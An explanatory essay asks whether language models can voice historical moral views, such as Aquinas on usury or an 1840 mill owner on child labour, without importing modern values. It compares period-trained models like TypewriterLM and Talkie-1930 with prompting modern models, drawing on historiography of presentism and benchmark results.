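# Can language models voice the moral views of the past without importing modern ones?

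## What presentism and anachronism mean when a machine speaks for the past

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which words are likely to come next. People ask such programs to speak as historical figures or as ordinary people of an earlier century, and some researchers now train models only on old text for this purpose. Many of the users' questions are moral, such as how a decent person could own slaves or think a loan at five per cent was a kind of theft. The best-known models were trained mostly on recent text, and present-day developers then shaped how they answer, so an answer can sound old but rely on modern reasoning.

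*Anachronism* means placing a fact, word, concept, reason or moral verdict in a period where it does not belong. *Presentism* means understanding or describing the past through present-day assumptions and values. The opposite error, *caricature*, means exaggerating differences from today until the past looks stranger or cruder than it was.

### A friar on lending at interest

Suppose a user tells a model to speak as a thirteenth-century friar and asks whether it is wrong to lend money at interest. A good standard for judging the answer is the work of Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican friar who addressed this question in the second part of the second part of *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), question 78. Fordham University's Medieval Sourcebook, which prints the passage as *On Usury*, dates it to about 1269–71.

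Aquinas thinks it is wrong to charge for the use of lent money, and he argues from what a loan is. People use some things by using them up. Nobody can drink wine and still have it, so the use of wine cannot be separated from the wine itself, and lending it means handing over ownership. A lender who wants the same quantity back, plus a price for the use, is charging twice for one thing or selling something that does not exist. A tenant, by contrast, can live in a house without destroying it, so the owner can sell the use, keep the ownership and take the house back at the end. Following Aristotle, Aquinas holds that money exists chiefly for exchange and that people use it by parting with it, so he groups it with wine and wheat. He calls a payment for the use of lent money usury, and says the usurer must give it back.

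The crudest mistake a model can make is to include a fact from after the period it is voicing, which anyone with a reference book can catch. For example, it might have a friar cite John Calvin's more lenient view of interest, even though Calvin wrote in the sixteenth century, after the friar's time.

An imitation can get the style wrong even when every fact is right. A simulated friar who lists several perspectives on lending in bullet points and concludes that the issue is complex is writing like a chatbot. Aquinas instead showed fairness to his opponents by setting out their objections first, quoting an authority against them, giving his own answer, and then replying to the objections one at a time. But a program could copy this structure and still fill it with twenty-first-century ethics.

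Modern concepts are harder to spot, especially when the word is familiar. Aquinas writes that usury leads to inequality (*inaequalitas* in the bilingual text of *The Sin of Usury*), which is contrary to justice. He means that the two sides of the bargain do not balance, because the borrower gives back more than he got, but a modern reader may well think he means the gap between rich and poor. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume an idea is modern because its name is. The term "opportunity cost" would be an anachronism in a friar's mouth, but Aquinas considers the idea when he asks whether a lender may charge for the profit he could have made with his money in the meantime. He says no, since the lender would be selling what he does not yet have and may never get.

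A model can also give the wrong verdict. If it voices a friar who allows moderate interest and condemns only extortionate rates, it is using "usury" in its everyday modern sense. Aquinas counted any charge for the use of lent money as usury.

A model can reach the right verdict for modern reasons. Speaking as a friar, for example, it might condemn interest because lenders exploit vulnerable borrowers. This verdict agrees with Aquinas, so a test that scored only verdicts would pass it. The reason also has some support in his text. Aquinas quotes the verse in Exodus against oppressing the poor with usuries, and when an objector points out that the borrower pays freely, he replies that the borrower pays "under a certain necessity", because he needs money that he cannot otherwise get. But Aquinas's main argument, which does not depend on either remark, is that the lender charges for a use that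 he cannot separate from the money. That argument still applies when one rich merchant lends to another at a low rate and both are satisfied, although the complaint about exploitation does not. A model that relies on the modern reason will go wrong in cases like this, so verdicts and reasons need to be scored separately.

Aquinas's position on usury includes allowances that would be lost in a caricature of a friar who calls all profit theft and every merchant damned. He lets a lender agree on compensation for a loss that the loan causes him. He lets an investor take a share of a merchant's profits, provided the money stays the investor's own and at his risk. He has no objection to a gift that the lender neither demanded nor bargained for, and he accepts that human law may leave usury unpunished, because a strict ban would deprive many people of some advantage.

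In the same passage, Aquinas explains the biblical permission to charge foreigners interest as a concession to the Jews' avarice, to which he says they were prone. A model that always left out this remark would sanitize Aquinas for modern readers, but building the whole answer on it would caricature him as a bigot. Even specialists find it difficult to judge how much weight to give such views. When Ted Underwood, Laura Nelson and Matthew Wilkens asked expert readers to judge machine-written passages for *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), one of the judgment calls was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

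Aquinas is also only one man, and an unusually systematic one. He lists seven objections to his own view, including that civil law permits usury and that a man who may hire out a silver cup may also hire out silver coin. These arguments were at least thinkable in 1270, so a model told to speak as an Italian merchant of that year could use them to defend interest without anachronism. Giving a period's morality in its own terms therefore means drawing on the reasons available to people of the time, including the ones they used against each other, rather than reciting one official answer.

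### What historians mean by presentism

The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield made the classic attack on presentism in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). He criticised historians who sided with Protestants and Whigs (the English party that favoured parliamentary power) and who told the past as a story of progress towards themselves. Their fault, he wrote, was to study the past "with direct and perpetual reference to the present". David Armitage notes in *In Defense of Presentism* (2023) that Butterfield did not use the word "presentism". Jardine (2003) warns that Butterfield's main concerns were very different from those of later historians of science, who borrow his vocabulary to condemn imposing modern categories on people who lacked them. Today's broad definition of presentism is thus partly a later extension of his idea.

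Butterfield's account of how the error works still applies here. A writer focused on the present asks how religious liberty arose, and soon sorts the people of the sixteenth century into its friends and enemies. A historian of the period is more likely to ask why people then were so inclined to persecute. On usury, the first writer would ask whether Aquinas anticipated consumer protection, while the historian would ask why he thought charging for a loan of wheat was like selling one thing twice. Butterfield himself uses Aquinas as an example. A sentence of Aquinas's may sound so odd to modern readers that they dismiss him as a fool or an utterly alien mind, which Butterfield regards as a refusal to make the effort of understanding. He therefore warns against caricaturing the past as well as making it too familiar.

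Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, supplied a sharper test in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969): nobody can say that an agent meant or did something if he could never have accepted that description of it. Skinner objected to "crediting a writer with a meaning he could not have intended to convey", a phrase that Alexander quotes in *The Triumvirate of the Cambridge School*. One of his cases was the Levellers, radicals of the English Revolution who wanted more men to have the vote. A historian who calls them advocates of democracy, meaning a modern liberal democracy with a welfare state, fails the test. A model also fails it if its friar uses the language of consumer harm to object to interest. Aquinas, who wrote that charging interest was selling what does not exist, could hardly have recognised consumer harm as his own objection.

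Jeroen Bouterse, in *Nature and history* (2016), objects that sociologists and psychologists explain people in terms those people did not have, and that Skinner's rule would make all such explanation illegitimate. This seems right as an objection to a rule for historians. A historian may explain the medieval ban on usury by the economics of scarce credit, whether or not any friar thought that way. But a model given a friar's *persona* (the character or social position it is told to speak from) speaks in the first person, so the user will take every reason it gives as the friar's own.

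Bouterse also distinguishes two kinds of anachronism. A causal anachronism is a claim that something was true at a time when it could not have been. A conceptual anachronism applies a concept to a period that lacked it, which may be harmless in a historian's own description. But when a model has a persona use the modern concept, the conceptual anachronism becomes a causal one too, because the model attributes to a friar a thought that no friar could have had.

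Historians disagree about whether presentism is always a fault. In August 2022 James Sweet, then president of the American Historical Association, complained in his column in Perspectives on History, the association's magazine, that new work "often ignores the values and mores of people in their own times". His examples included the 1619 Project, which retells American history with slavery at its centre, and Supreme Court opinions on guns and abortion. Many members were angry, and two days later Sweet apologised for the harm he had caused and for seeming to rank some people's questions below others', though he still called "teleological presentism" a methodological flaw. The magazine then invited two critics, Malcolm Foley and Priya Satia, to reply.

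Armitage's essay is the fullest published defence of presentism. He counts at least five meanings of the term, from the belief that only the seeds of the present matter to a preference for recent history, and argues that some are compatible with good work. He reasons that historians write in the present, for living readers, and that the past can make a claim on people only in the present. In the closing passage, excerpted on the history website Bunk, he concludes that historians must embrace presentism to recognise the ethical questions the past raises.

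Michael Frazer, in *The Ethics of Interpretation in Political Theory and Intellectual History* (2019), treats the dispute as one about purposes. One scholar might read Machiavelli on mercenaries to learn about Renaissance Italy, while another wants to know whether he was right, now that private armies are back. Frazer defends both purposes, and thinks a reader might even be justified in taking liberties with a dead author's intentions if the living would benefit enough. He adds that Skinner later softened his claim that the historical method was the only possible one.

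None of this justifies having the friar worry about vulnerable consumers. What Aquinas's argument would imply for payday loans is a legitimate presentist question, but the user in the example asked for the friar's own view. A model that answers the payday-loan question in the friar's voice misleads that user.

### Voicing a view and endorsing it

An actor who plays Iago does not recommend slander. In the same way, a model that writes, as a friar, that all usury is sin has *voiced* a view without *endorsing* it. We can say that a model endorses a view, without making a claim about its beliefs, if it gives that view when a user asks directly and no persona is in play. Developers train today's commercial models to have a fairly steady default character and opinions, so one can tell whether a model is playing a part by comparing what it writes with those defaults.

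A model's default voice can carry over into the role it is playing. A model playing a friar, for example, may apologise for the friar's century or add that attitudes have since changed. Underwood and colleagues found a factual version of this in continuations that contained disclaimers of the form "in 1914, it is not yet known that". The reverse can also happen if a model keeps offering the persona's opinions after the user has dropped the persona.

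The distinction is weaker for a *period-trained model*, one that has learned only from text written before a chosen date, because it has no modern character beneath the persona. If somebody asks it a direct question about race or marriage, it draws on old books and gives the old moral view by default. That may suit a researcher better than a schoolteacher. It also affects how to read experiments, because a moral questionnaire that the model answers without a persona measures its default views, not how well it can portray anybody else.

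### How a model comes by a period voice

Training starts with a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are pieces of about a word or less. The program receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that did come next would have scored slightly higher. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Grammar, facts, styles and habitual lines of argument all help predict the next token, so the parameters come to reflect all of them. The result is a *base model*, which can only continue text. It continues half a sermon with more sermon, and it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

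This procedure does not separate what the model learns by century. The training data of a *modern model*, one trained mostly on recent text, very probably includes Aquinas on usury. It also includes lecture notes about him and far more writing on predatory lending, and the model uses the same parameters for all of it.

*Post-training* turns the base model into something that can hold a conversation. Developers train it on examples of good answers. Then people or other models rate its replies, and developers adjust its parameters to make highly rated replies more likely. The model learns to follow instructions, be helpful and even-handed, and decline some requests. People living today rate the replies and write the guidelines, so this stage is an obvious way for present-day values to enter the model, however old the original text is.

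A user or researcher can try for a period voice in three ways:

- **Prompting** leaves the parameters alone. The user describes the persona and the date, and perhaps pastes in passages from the period as a model to follow.
- **Fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of old texts. This does change the parameters, but it starts from everything that the model has already learned. Underwood and colleagues did it with roughly 200 passages from the years 1905–1914, for $29.50.
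- **Training from scratch** uses only text from before a *cutoff date*. The same researchers made a prototype, GPT-1914, from 26.5 billion tokens of books published between 1880 and 1914. It took eight specialised processors 90 hours, at an estimated cost of $1,440, and the result was a very small model by current standards.

Even a model trained from scratch on old texts is open to *leakage*, the entry of later knowledge, language or values that it is meant to lack. Leakage can come from a book misdated in a library catalogue or a modern preface in a reprint. Such a model also needs post-training before it can answer questions, and Underwood and colleagues point out that there are no authentic conversations between a twenty-first-century questioner and a respondent from 1914 to train it on.

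This third route isn't practical for the friar, because nothing close to 26.5 billion tokens survives from the thirteenth century. Experimenters have mostly worked with English from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, from which many printed texts survive. Their findings may not apply to periods with fewer surviving texts.

### Where the positions part

Some researchers hold that a model must be trained only on period text, because it cannot import ideas absent from its training data. Underwood and colleagues tentatively lean this way. Others prefer to have a modern model play the part. They argue that reasoning like Aquinas's, with its distinctions and replies, takes ability, that small models trained on old books have much less of it, and that careful prompting or fine-tuning can deal with the anachronism. Sceptics of both approaches argue that no model recovers past minds, because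 writing preserves only part of what people thought and, as the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued, every interpretation combines the interpreter's own outlook with that of the past.

Some of this disagreement is philosophical, but much of it is about facts. Do modern values show through when a modern model plays a historical part? Does training on old text keep modern influence out, despite leakage and post-training? Which kind of model writes most convincingly from within a period? Do the models' moral verdicts match what people of the time thought? Evidence is scarcest for the last question, because only a minority of people in the past recorded their moral verdicts, and fewer still recorded their reasons.

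## The case for training models only on text from the period

Supporters of training models only on old text object that all modern models "cannot forget", as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs*. All three study economic history at the University of Zurich, where they have trained a family of period models as an alternative. They call it Ranke-4B, after Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was.

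### The argument from hindsight

Telling a modern model that the year is 1938 makes words that suit 1938 more likely, but the model still calculates those likelihoods with parameters shaped by later text. Göttlich and colleagues conclude that not even the most advanced prompt "can fully remove this hindsight bias". They don't think fine-tuning solves the problem either.

Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* applies the argument to a much shorter gap. When a user asks a model to "go back" to 2005, the model keeps everything it has learned about the years since. It makes a few adjustments to a broad idea of contemporary fiction, producing a "historical blur" that is plausible in its details but doesn't fit the period.

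Göttlich and colleagues use the example of the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. A historian who studies it cannot un-know the Second World War and the Holocaust, and in their view neither can a modern model. Suppose a user asks for a defence of the agreement by a London clerk in the week after it was signed. Whether the clerk thought it was right would have depended partly on how likely he thought a lasting peace was. A modern model has learned from many books that the peace failed and that later generations despised the agreement. It may give the clerk forebodings he did not have, or portray him as a fool for ignoring what every reader can see coming.

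Göttlich and colleagues make the argument mainly about knowledge of events, but it extends easily to values. A modern model learned its moral vocabulary from the same text as its facts, and a prompt can't delete either. Göttlich and colleagues do claim that "time-locked" models such as theirs more reliably reproduce a period's beliefs, uncertainties and normative judgments, but their essay gives no measurements to support this.

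Hindsight is also a problem for researchers who want to test foresight. If a modern model, speaking as a diplomat of 1912, predicts a general war, it may be repeating what it learned about 1914. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, call a strict cutoff date "the cleanest fix" for this problem. Underwood and colleagues describe training on period text as "the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism". Göttlich and colleagues describe a project by Cheng, Kranz and Ahnert that uses prompting to give a model a temporal identity and then checks its answers for anachronisms. The project's next step is to train a base model on time-restricted text.

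The argument shows that a modern model retains later knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge appears in what it writes. A novelist who knows how a war ended can still write a convincing character who doesn't, and only tests can show whether a model can do the same.

### Simulated participants from populations that no longer exist

Psychologists have a different reason to want such models, since they cannot survey people who are dead. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, an opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) propose training models on historical texts to simulate populations of participants. Researchers could then give these "faux individuals" the surveys and experiments that psychologists now give to living volunteers.

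Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes two of their suggestions. Researchers might compare how readily Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games, in which players decide how to share or pool money. They might also measure the attitudes to gender roles typical among ancient Persians or medieval Europeans. In an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, lead author Michael Varnum also suggests studying whether men and women in past societies differed, as they do in surveys today, in preferring many sexual partners or one committed relationship. Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD*, an advertisement for a doctoral project that takes up the idea, lists authoritarianism, belief in free will and concern for purity as topics.

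Several of these measures bear directly on morality. Concern for purity, for instance, is the tendency to condemn acts as unclean or degrading even when they hurt nobody. But a questionnaire score could show that simulated Victorians condemn something more strongly than people do now without showing whether they do so for Victorian reasons.

Varnum was encouraged by work on living populations. In one project, researchers used ChatGPT to simulate the participants in 70 large survey experiments, and the simulated results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. He also cites findings that current models resemble Westerners and English speakers more than they resemble most of humanity. If models reflect the outlook of whoever wrote their training text, he reasons, then a different body of text should yield a different outlook. This is a fair inference, but the correlation of 0.9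 was persuasive because the researchers could compare the simulated answers with real ones, and there are no survey results from Vikings to allow the same check.

Varnum and colleagues concede that surviving texts probably don't represent the whole population of a period. Elites wrote most of them, so "it could be hard to generalize from these models". In the interview Varnum calls this a "really vexing challenge" and offers two partial remedies. Researchers could check the models' answers against other historical evidence, where it exists. They could also adjust the answers using what psychologists know about the effects of social class on people today. But this adjustment assumes that class shaped minds in the past as it does now, and a model of the past is supposed to help test such assumptions. Varnum calls the remedies imperfect and the whole idea "kind of speculative". He expected the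 work to begin with the last 100 or 150 years, and model builders have begun there.

### Building a model from old text

The model that Luo and colleagues built, TypewriterLM, is a good example of how this works, because they document every stage.

The training corpus contains about 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. The first date is a conventional starting point for Late Modern English, and the second is the last full year before the First World War. Institutional Books, a collection of digitised books from Harvard's library, supplies 97.7% of the tokens, and books from the British Library supply another 1.7%. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers, pamphlets and the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The court records, which are closer to ordinary speech, make up 0.07% of the total.

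Every document needs a reliable date. Luo and colleagues relied on the dates in the library records. In a Hacker News exchange about misdated sources (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), Göttlich explained that the Ranke-4B team drops documents of doubtful date and takes the latest date where several are possible. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) also checked the content of documents for Talkie-1930, another period-trained model. They filtered the collection with a program that looks in each document for short sequences of words typical of a later time.

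Next, software has to turn pictures of pages into text (optical character recognition). The software often misreads old type and stained pages. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Levine and colleagues reproduce, "the people" comes out as "^he people", and whole lines are unreadable. They measured the effect of such errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. A model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Newer recognition software that contains a language model makes fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

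Luo and colleagues dealt with the problem mostly by throwing text away. They kept only those Harvard books that scored above 92 for recognition quality, and discarded paragraphs shorter than 100 characters and fragments full of capitals or symbols. They rejoined words that the software had split at the end of a line. They also removed text that libraries and websites had added, such as ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names and web addresses.

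The model also needs a vocabulary of tokens. Luo and colleagues made one of 32,000 tokens with byte-pair encoding, a standard method that starts with the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones remain in pieces. A vocabulary made only from the old books therefore reflects which words were common then, whereas a modern vocabulary would probably have single tokens for words such as "internet", which never appear in the model's training text.

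The last stage is next-token training, also called pretraining. TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, trained on about 140 billion tokens by going through the same 54 billion nearly 2.6 times, to get more out of a limited supply of text. The model still needs post-training, which can bring modern influence back in.

The four best-documented models of this kind differ a good deal in size and training text. The figures for Ranke-4B come from a summary of the project on daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

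| Model | Parameters | Dates of the text | Amount of text | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 774 million | 1880–1914 | 26.5 billion tokens | Books from the HathiTrust digital library |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946, with a model for each | 80 billion tokens | Historical text |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | Almost entirely books from Harvard's library |
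| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | Up to the end of 1930 | 260 billion tokens | Books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law |

Some of these cutoff dates have little to do with history. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because of current American copyright limits.

### What the shortage of old text costs

Publishers in 1913 produced far less text than the internet does, and much of it is lost or badly scanned. Luo and colleagues measured the effect on ability with three standard multiple-choice tests. Two are the easy and hard sets of ARC, which contain school science questions. The third, HellaSwag, asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each. For comparison, they included GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained on modern text, and Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model that is far behind today's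 best. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Base model | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

TypewriterLM is nearly twice the size of Qwen3-4B but scores far lower on every test. It barely beats guessing on the hard science questions. Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, does about as well on HellaSwag as GPT-2 XL, which has 1.55 billion.

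Some of this gap comes from the tests, which are in modern English. Luo and colleagues used a modern model to put about 2,000 HellaSwag questions into old-fashioned prose. The questions covered fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". On the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie-1930 scored 52.3%, almost level with Qwen3-4B. A large period-trained model may therefore handle everyday common sense in period language about as well as a small modern one, although the test used a modern model's imitation of period language.

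For a cleaner comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie-1930 with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models performed similarly on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that bad transcription and the subjects old books cover account for the rest of the difference.

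The models also do poorly on questions about their own periods. Luo and colleagues asked conversational versions of the models about events from before each model's cutoff date, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate detail not in the question. The better version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for 6.2% of events and Talkie-1930 for 34.5%. But the events came from Wikipedia's timelines, and the researchers kept only those that a modern model could date. The test is therefore weighted towards events that people now consider important, and a writer in 1900 might have chosen different ones.

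None of these tests measures moral reasoning, but a model that can't sustain an argument can't give anyone's reasons well. It could sound like a medieval friar and still be unable to explain why wine differs from a house. For example, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-1914 a passage from a 1913 book that was about to explain the use of cold light in photography. The output had the confident tone of a technical manual and referred to an earlier page that did not exist, but its advice made no sense: a photographer who wants a picture to develop faster must not let the temperature fall too low, or the image will become too dark.

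More text should help. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues estimated that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they thought was enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be several years behind the modern models now used for the same task.

### What the argument assumes

Set out in full, the case for period training needs six premises:

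1. A prompt cannot remove what a modern model has learned about later times. This follows from how the models work.
2. That later learning affects what the model writes, even when it is playing a part. This is empirical.
3. A model cannot import ideas that are absent from its training text. This is close to being true by definition.
4. The boundary holds, so that no later text gets into the training. This is empirical.
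5. The model speaks from one period. This is empirical.
6. What the model writes reflects what people of the period thought. This is empirical.

A model trained only on text from the period may still express ideas absent from that text, because it can combine old ideas into new ones. Levine and colleagues hope to find out whether models like theirs can arrive at inventions made after their cutoff dates. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own. The same could happen in ethics. If a model with a cutoff date of 1850 produced an argument that nobody published until 1950, it would not have imported anything. Its argument might even show that the idea was available in 1850. But a researcher could draw that conclusion only after ruling out a later book in the training text, and both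 Luo's and Levine's teams have found some later material in their models.

The assumption that a model reflects a single period looks weak for several of these models, because a cutoff date sets only the end of the period. TypewriterLM's text covers more than two centuries, with most of it from the nineteenth. For more than half of that time Britain allowed slavery in its colonies, and it capped interest rates until 1854, so the model has learned from people who lived under quite different laws. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes such a model as "a simulated collectivity" rather than any one person.

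Luo and colleagues ran a small, relevant test, though on the meanings of words rather than morals. They asked TypewriterLM to define nine words whose meanings shifted during the Industrial Revolution. It defined "train" as carriages behind a locomotive, but "coach" as a covered vehicle drawn by two horses and "matches" as the act of matching, with no mention of anything that lights a fire. The definitions thus came from different stages of the same change. The model could mix moral views in the same way, combining a view of marriage from 1750 with a view of poverty from 1890.

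A user could tell a period-trained model which year to speak from, but the argument from hindsight then applies to that model too. Asking TypewriterLM to speak as a Jamaican planter of 1780 does not remove what it learned about the abolition of slavery, just as a similar prompt does not remove what a modern model learned about the Second World War. Training on a narrower range of dates, such as the 35 years GPT-1914 covers, would help, but it also leaves less text to learn from, which weakens the model's ability to reason.

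Göttlich and colleagues write of "thought worlds" that researchers can reconstruct from text, while *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* counters that historical language models capture the structure of surviving archives, not past minds. Training rewards a model for predicting what people printed, whether or not they believed it. A Victorian novelist who privately doubted that adultery ruins a woman might still have ended the book with her ruin because publishers and lending libraries expected it, and a model trained on the book would have no way to learn of the doubt.

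## The case for asking modern models to play the part

A modern model might have learned of that Victorian novelist's private doubt, because families and scholars often publish letters and diaries long after the writer's death. Anne Lister, a Yorkshire landowner who died in 1840, wrote parts of her diary in code, including passages where she called her love of women natural and instinctive. Those passages first appeared in print in the 1980s, so a model trained only on books published by 1913 cannot have learned from them how she reasoned about her own conduct.

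Modern models also draw on a much wider range of old text. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen points out that today's commercial models learned from Sanskrit commentaries, medieval Persian poetry and Victorian advertisements as well as from Reddit. This matters most for a persona like the friar, whose century left too little text to train a model solely on that period. A modern model can combine the surviving text with skill in argument learned from everything else.

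*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language writing of 1831–1930. It found that period-trained models "cannot compete with commercial models" when both write freely. A model needs skill in free-form writing to apply a persona's principles to new cases and answer objections.

Supporters can also argue that hindsight helps. A historian reads *inaequalitas* in Aquinas correctly because she knows both what he meant by it and what "inequality" suggests today. Someone who knew only one of the meanings would not notice the difference. Users' questions can also contain words whose meanings have changed. If a user asks a mill owner of 1840 whether factory work leaves children with trauma, a model trained only on earlier text would probably take "trauma" to mean a bodily wound. A modern model can recognise that the question is about lasting harm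 to the mind, and have the mill owner answer it in words he would have understood.

### The argument from reflection

Underwood and his co-authors suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from "fostering higher levels of self-conscious reflection" rather than from keeping later knowledge out of models. Their evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models could often distinguish their own unconvincing answers from authentic ones. When shown one of their low-scoring answers beside an authentic answer from the period, they picked the authentic one 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

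A model can sometimes also explain why a passage seems inauthentic. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 had to find two imitations among four sentences about sleeves. The other two came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It rejected one machine-written sentence for naming no fabric, trade name or type of sleeve, details a real fashion writer would have included so that readers knew what to ask for. A model might notice in the same way that a mill owner it is voicing talks about children in general and never mentions the Factory Act or the price of bread, and it could then rewrite the speech. But a model revising its own draft has no authentic passage to compare it with, so the task is harder than the one in the trial.

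Underwood and colleagues see Gadamer's "fusion of horizons", the idea behind the sceptics' objection, as a reason for optimism. If understanding the past always involves the present, a model's modern knowledge may help.

Experiments on factual knowledge give the argument qualified support. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as if their knowledge ended in a given year. This worked about 82.5% of the time when the question was directly about something later, but only about 19.2% when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, as then scheduled, but a model that fails gives 2021 because its training data covers the pandemic. Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time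 and OpenAI's o3 about half the time.

On moral questions, hindsight mostly affects a model's answers indirectly. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 shortened the factory day for women and young people, and the cotton trade survived it. A model that has learned this may make a mill owner sound as if he doesn't believe his own warnings of ruin, even if the user never mentions the Act.

More reasoning does not always help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success rate on a selection of the same indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the extra reasoning led it to retrieve later events. The rate rose to 66.4% when the model restated its cutoff and then briefly recalled relevant facts with their dates. Reflection seems to help when it focuses on what people knew at the time.

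### From a one-line prompt to a trained character

Suppose a user wants to ask a Manchester mill owner of 1840 whether it is right to employ children. The easiest method is a one-line prompt telling the model to be that man. Like any prompt, it doesn't change the model's parameters. It mainly removes anachronisms of style, such as modern diction and bullet points.

Breen objects that a model told to "act like Lincoln" is still a chatbot "underneath the top hat". In 2025, Underwood and colleagues found no evidence that simple prompting produces convincing results. Modern facts can also slip through. In an example from *TimeCapsule* (2026), GPT-5.1 defines an airplane as "a vehicle soaring above the clouds", which would be absurd in a simulation of 1875. Given only a simple prompt, the model may well turn the mill owner into a stock figure, either a villain who cares only for profit or a guilty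 man who admits that children belong in school.

A fuller prompt gives the date, place, genre and social position. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues attach such a description to every question, because a request for a "Victorian" view tends to produce stilted remarks about propriety. Victorians disagreed as much as people do now. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The description names a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, who gave much of the credit to Indians and noted that they had the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A British government report of 1882 said that Macaulay's influence had been decisive. Both answers are authentic, but only the first fits the description. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points out of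 100, so the model does use this information.

The mill owner's reasons should change in the same way. Suppose the prompt has him writing to a Manchester newspaper in March 1840, as a cotton spinner who obeys the Factory Act of 1833 and opposes the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain. He can now point out that the law already keeps children under nine out of cotton mills and limits those under thirteen to nine hours a day. He can argue that adult spinners depend on young assistants to join broken threads, so limiting young people's hours further would also stop the adults' work. He can cite the economist Nassau Senior, who claimed in 1837 that a mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of the day. And he can blame the landowners for the poverty that sends children to work, since their tariffs make bread expensive.

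Another detail might reverse the speaker's verdict. John Fielden, who owned large cotton mills at Todmorden, campaigned for a ten-hour day and published *The Curse of the Factory System* in 1836. The book drew partly on his memories of working in his father's mill as a boy. If the prompt makes the speaker Fielden's ally, he should condemn the long hours, and he can do so without modern ideas about childhood.

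Breen and his colleague Mackenzie Cooley built a prototype tool that extracts key terms from premodern scientific works. To simulate Sir Thomas Browne, a seventeenth-century English writer, Breen then gave a modern model the concepts that preoccupied Browne, along with his "epistemological modes", roughly his ways of establishing what is true. The simulated Browne discussed his work using concepts from *Pseudodoxia Epidemica*, Browne's book on common errors.

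This still changes only the prompt, but it gives the model material for its reasons as well as its voice, so it could displace modern concepts. For the mill owner, the list might include the term "free agent", since people in the factory debate argued about whether children could make their own bargains. Breen wants to explore Browne's "mental furniture", the assumptions, authorities and associations that shaped what Browne could think. He does not claim to recover Browne's mind. His one example concerns natural philosophy rather than morals, and he gives no measurements. Supplying old concepts also does not remove new ones, so a model could use every term on the list and still make a modern argument.

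Another approach is to check the model's answer after it is written, as Cheng, Kranz and Ahnert do with what Göttlich and colleagues call "validation layers". These checks don't change the model, and they work best on facts. They could catch a mill owner of 1840 citing Friedrich Engels's 1845 book on the English working class, but would probably pass one who says that every child deserves a childhood, because all those words were in use before 1840. A program that estimates the date of a passage from its language, like one that Underwood and colleagues trained, might catch subtler slips. Underwood and colleagues give the example of "primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. But modern moral reasoning written in convincing period prose could still get through.

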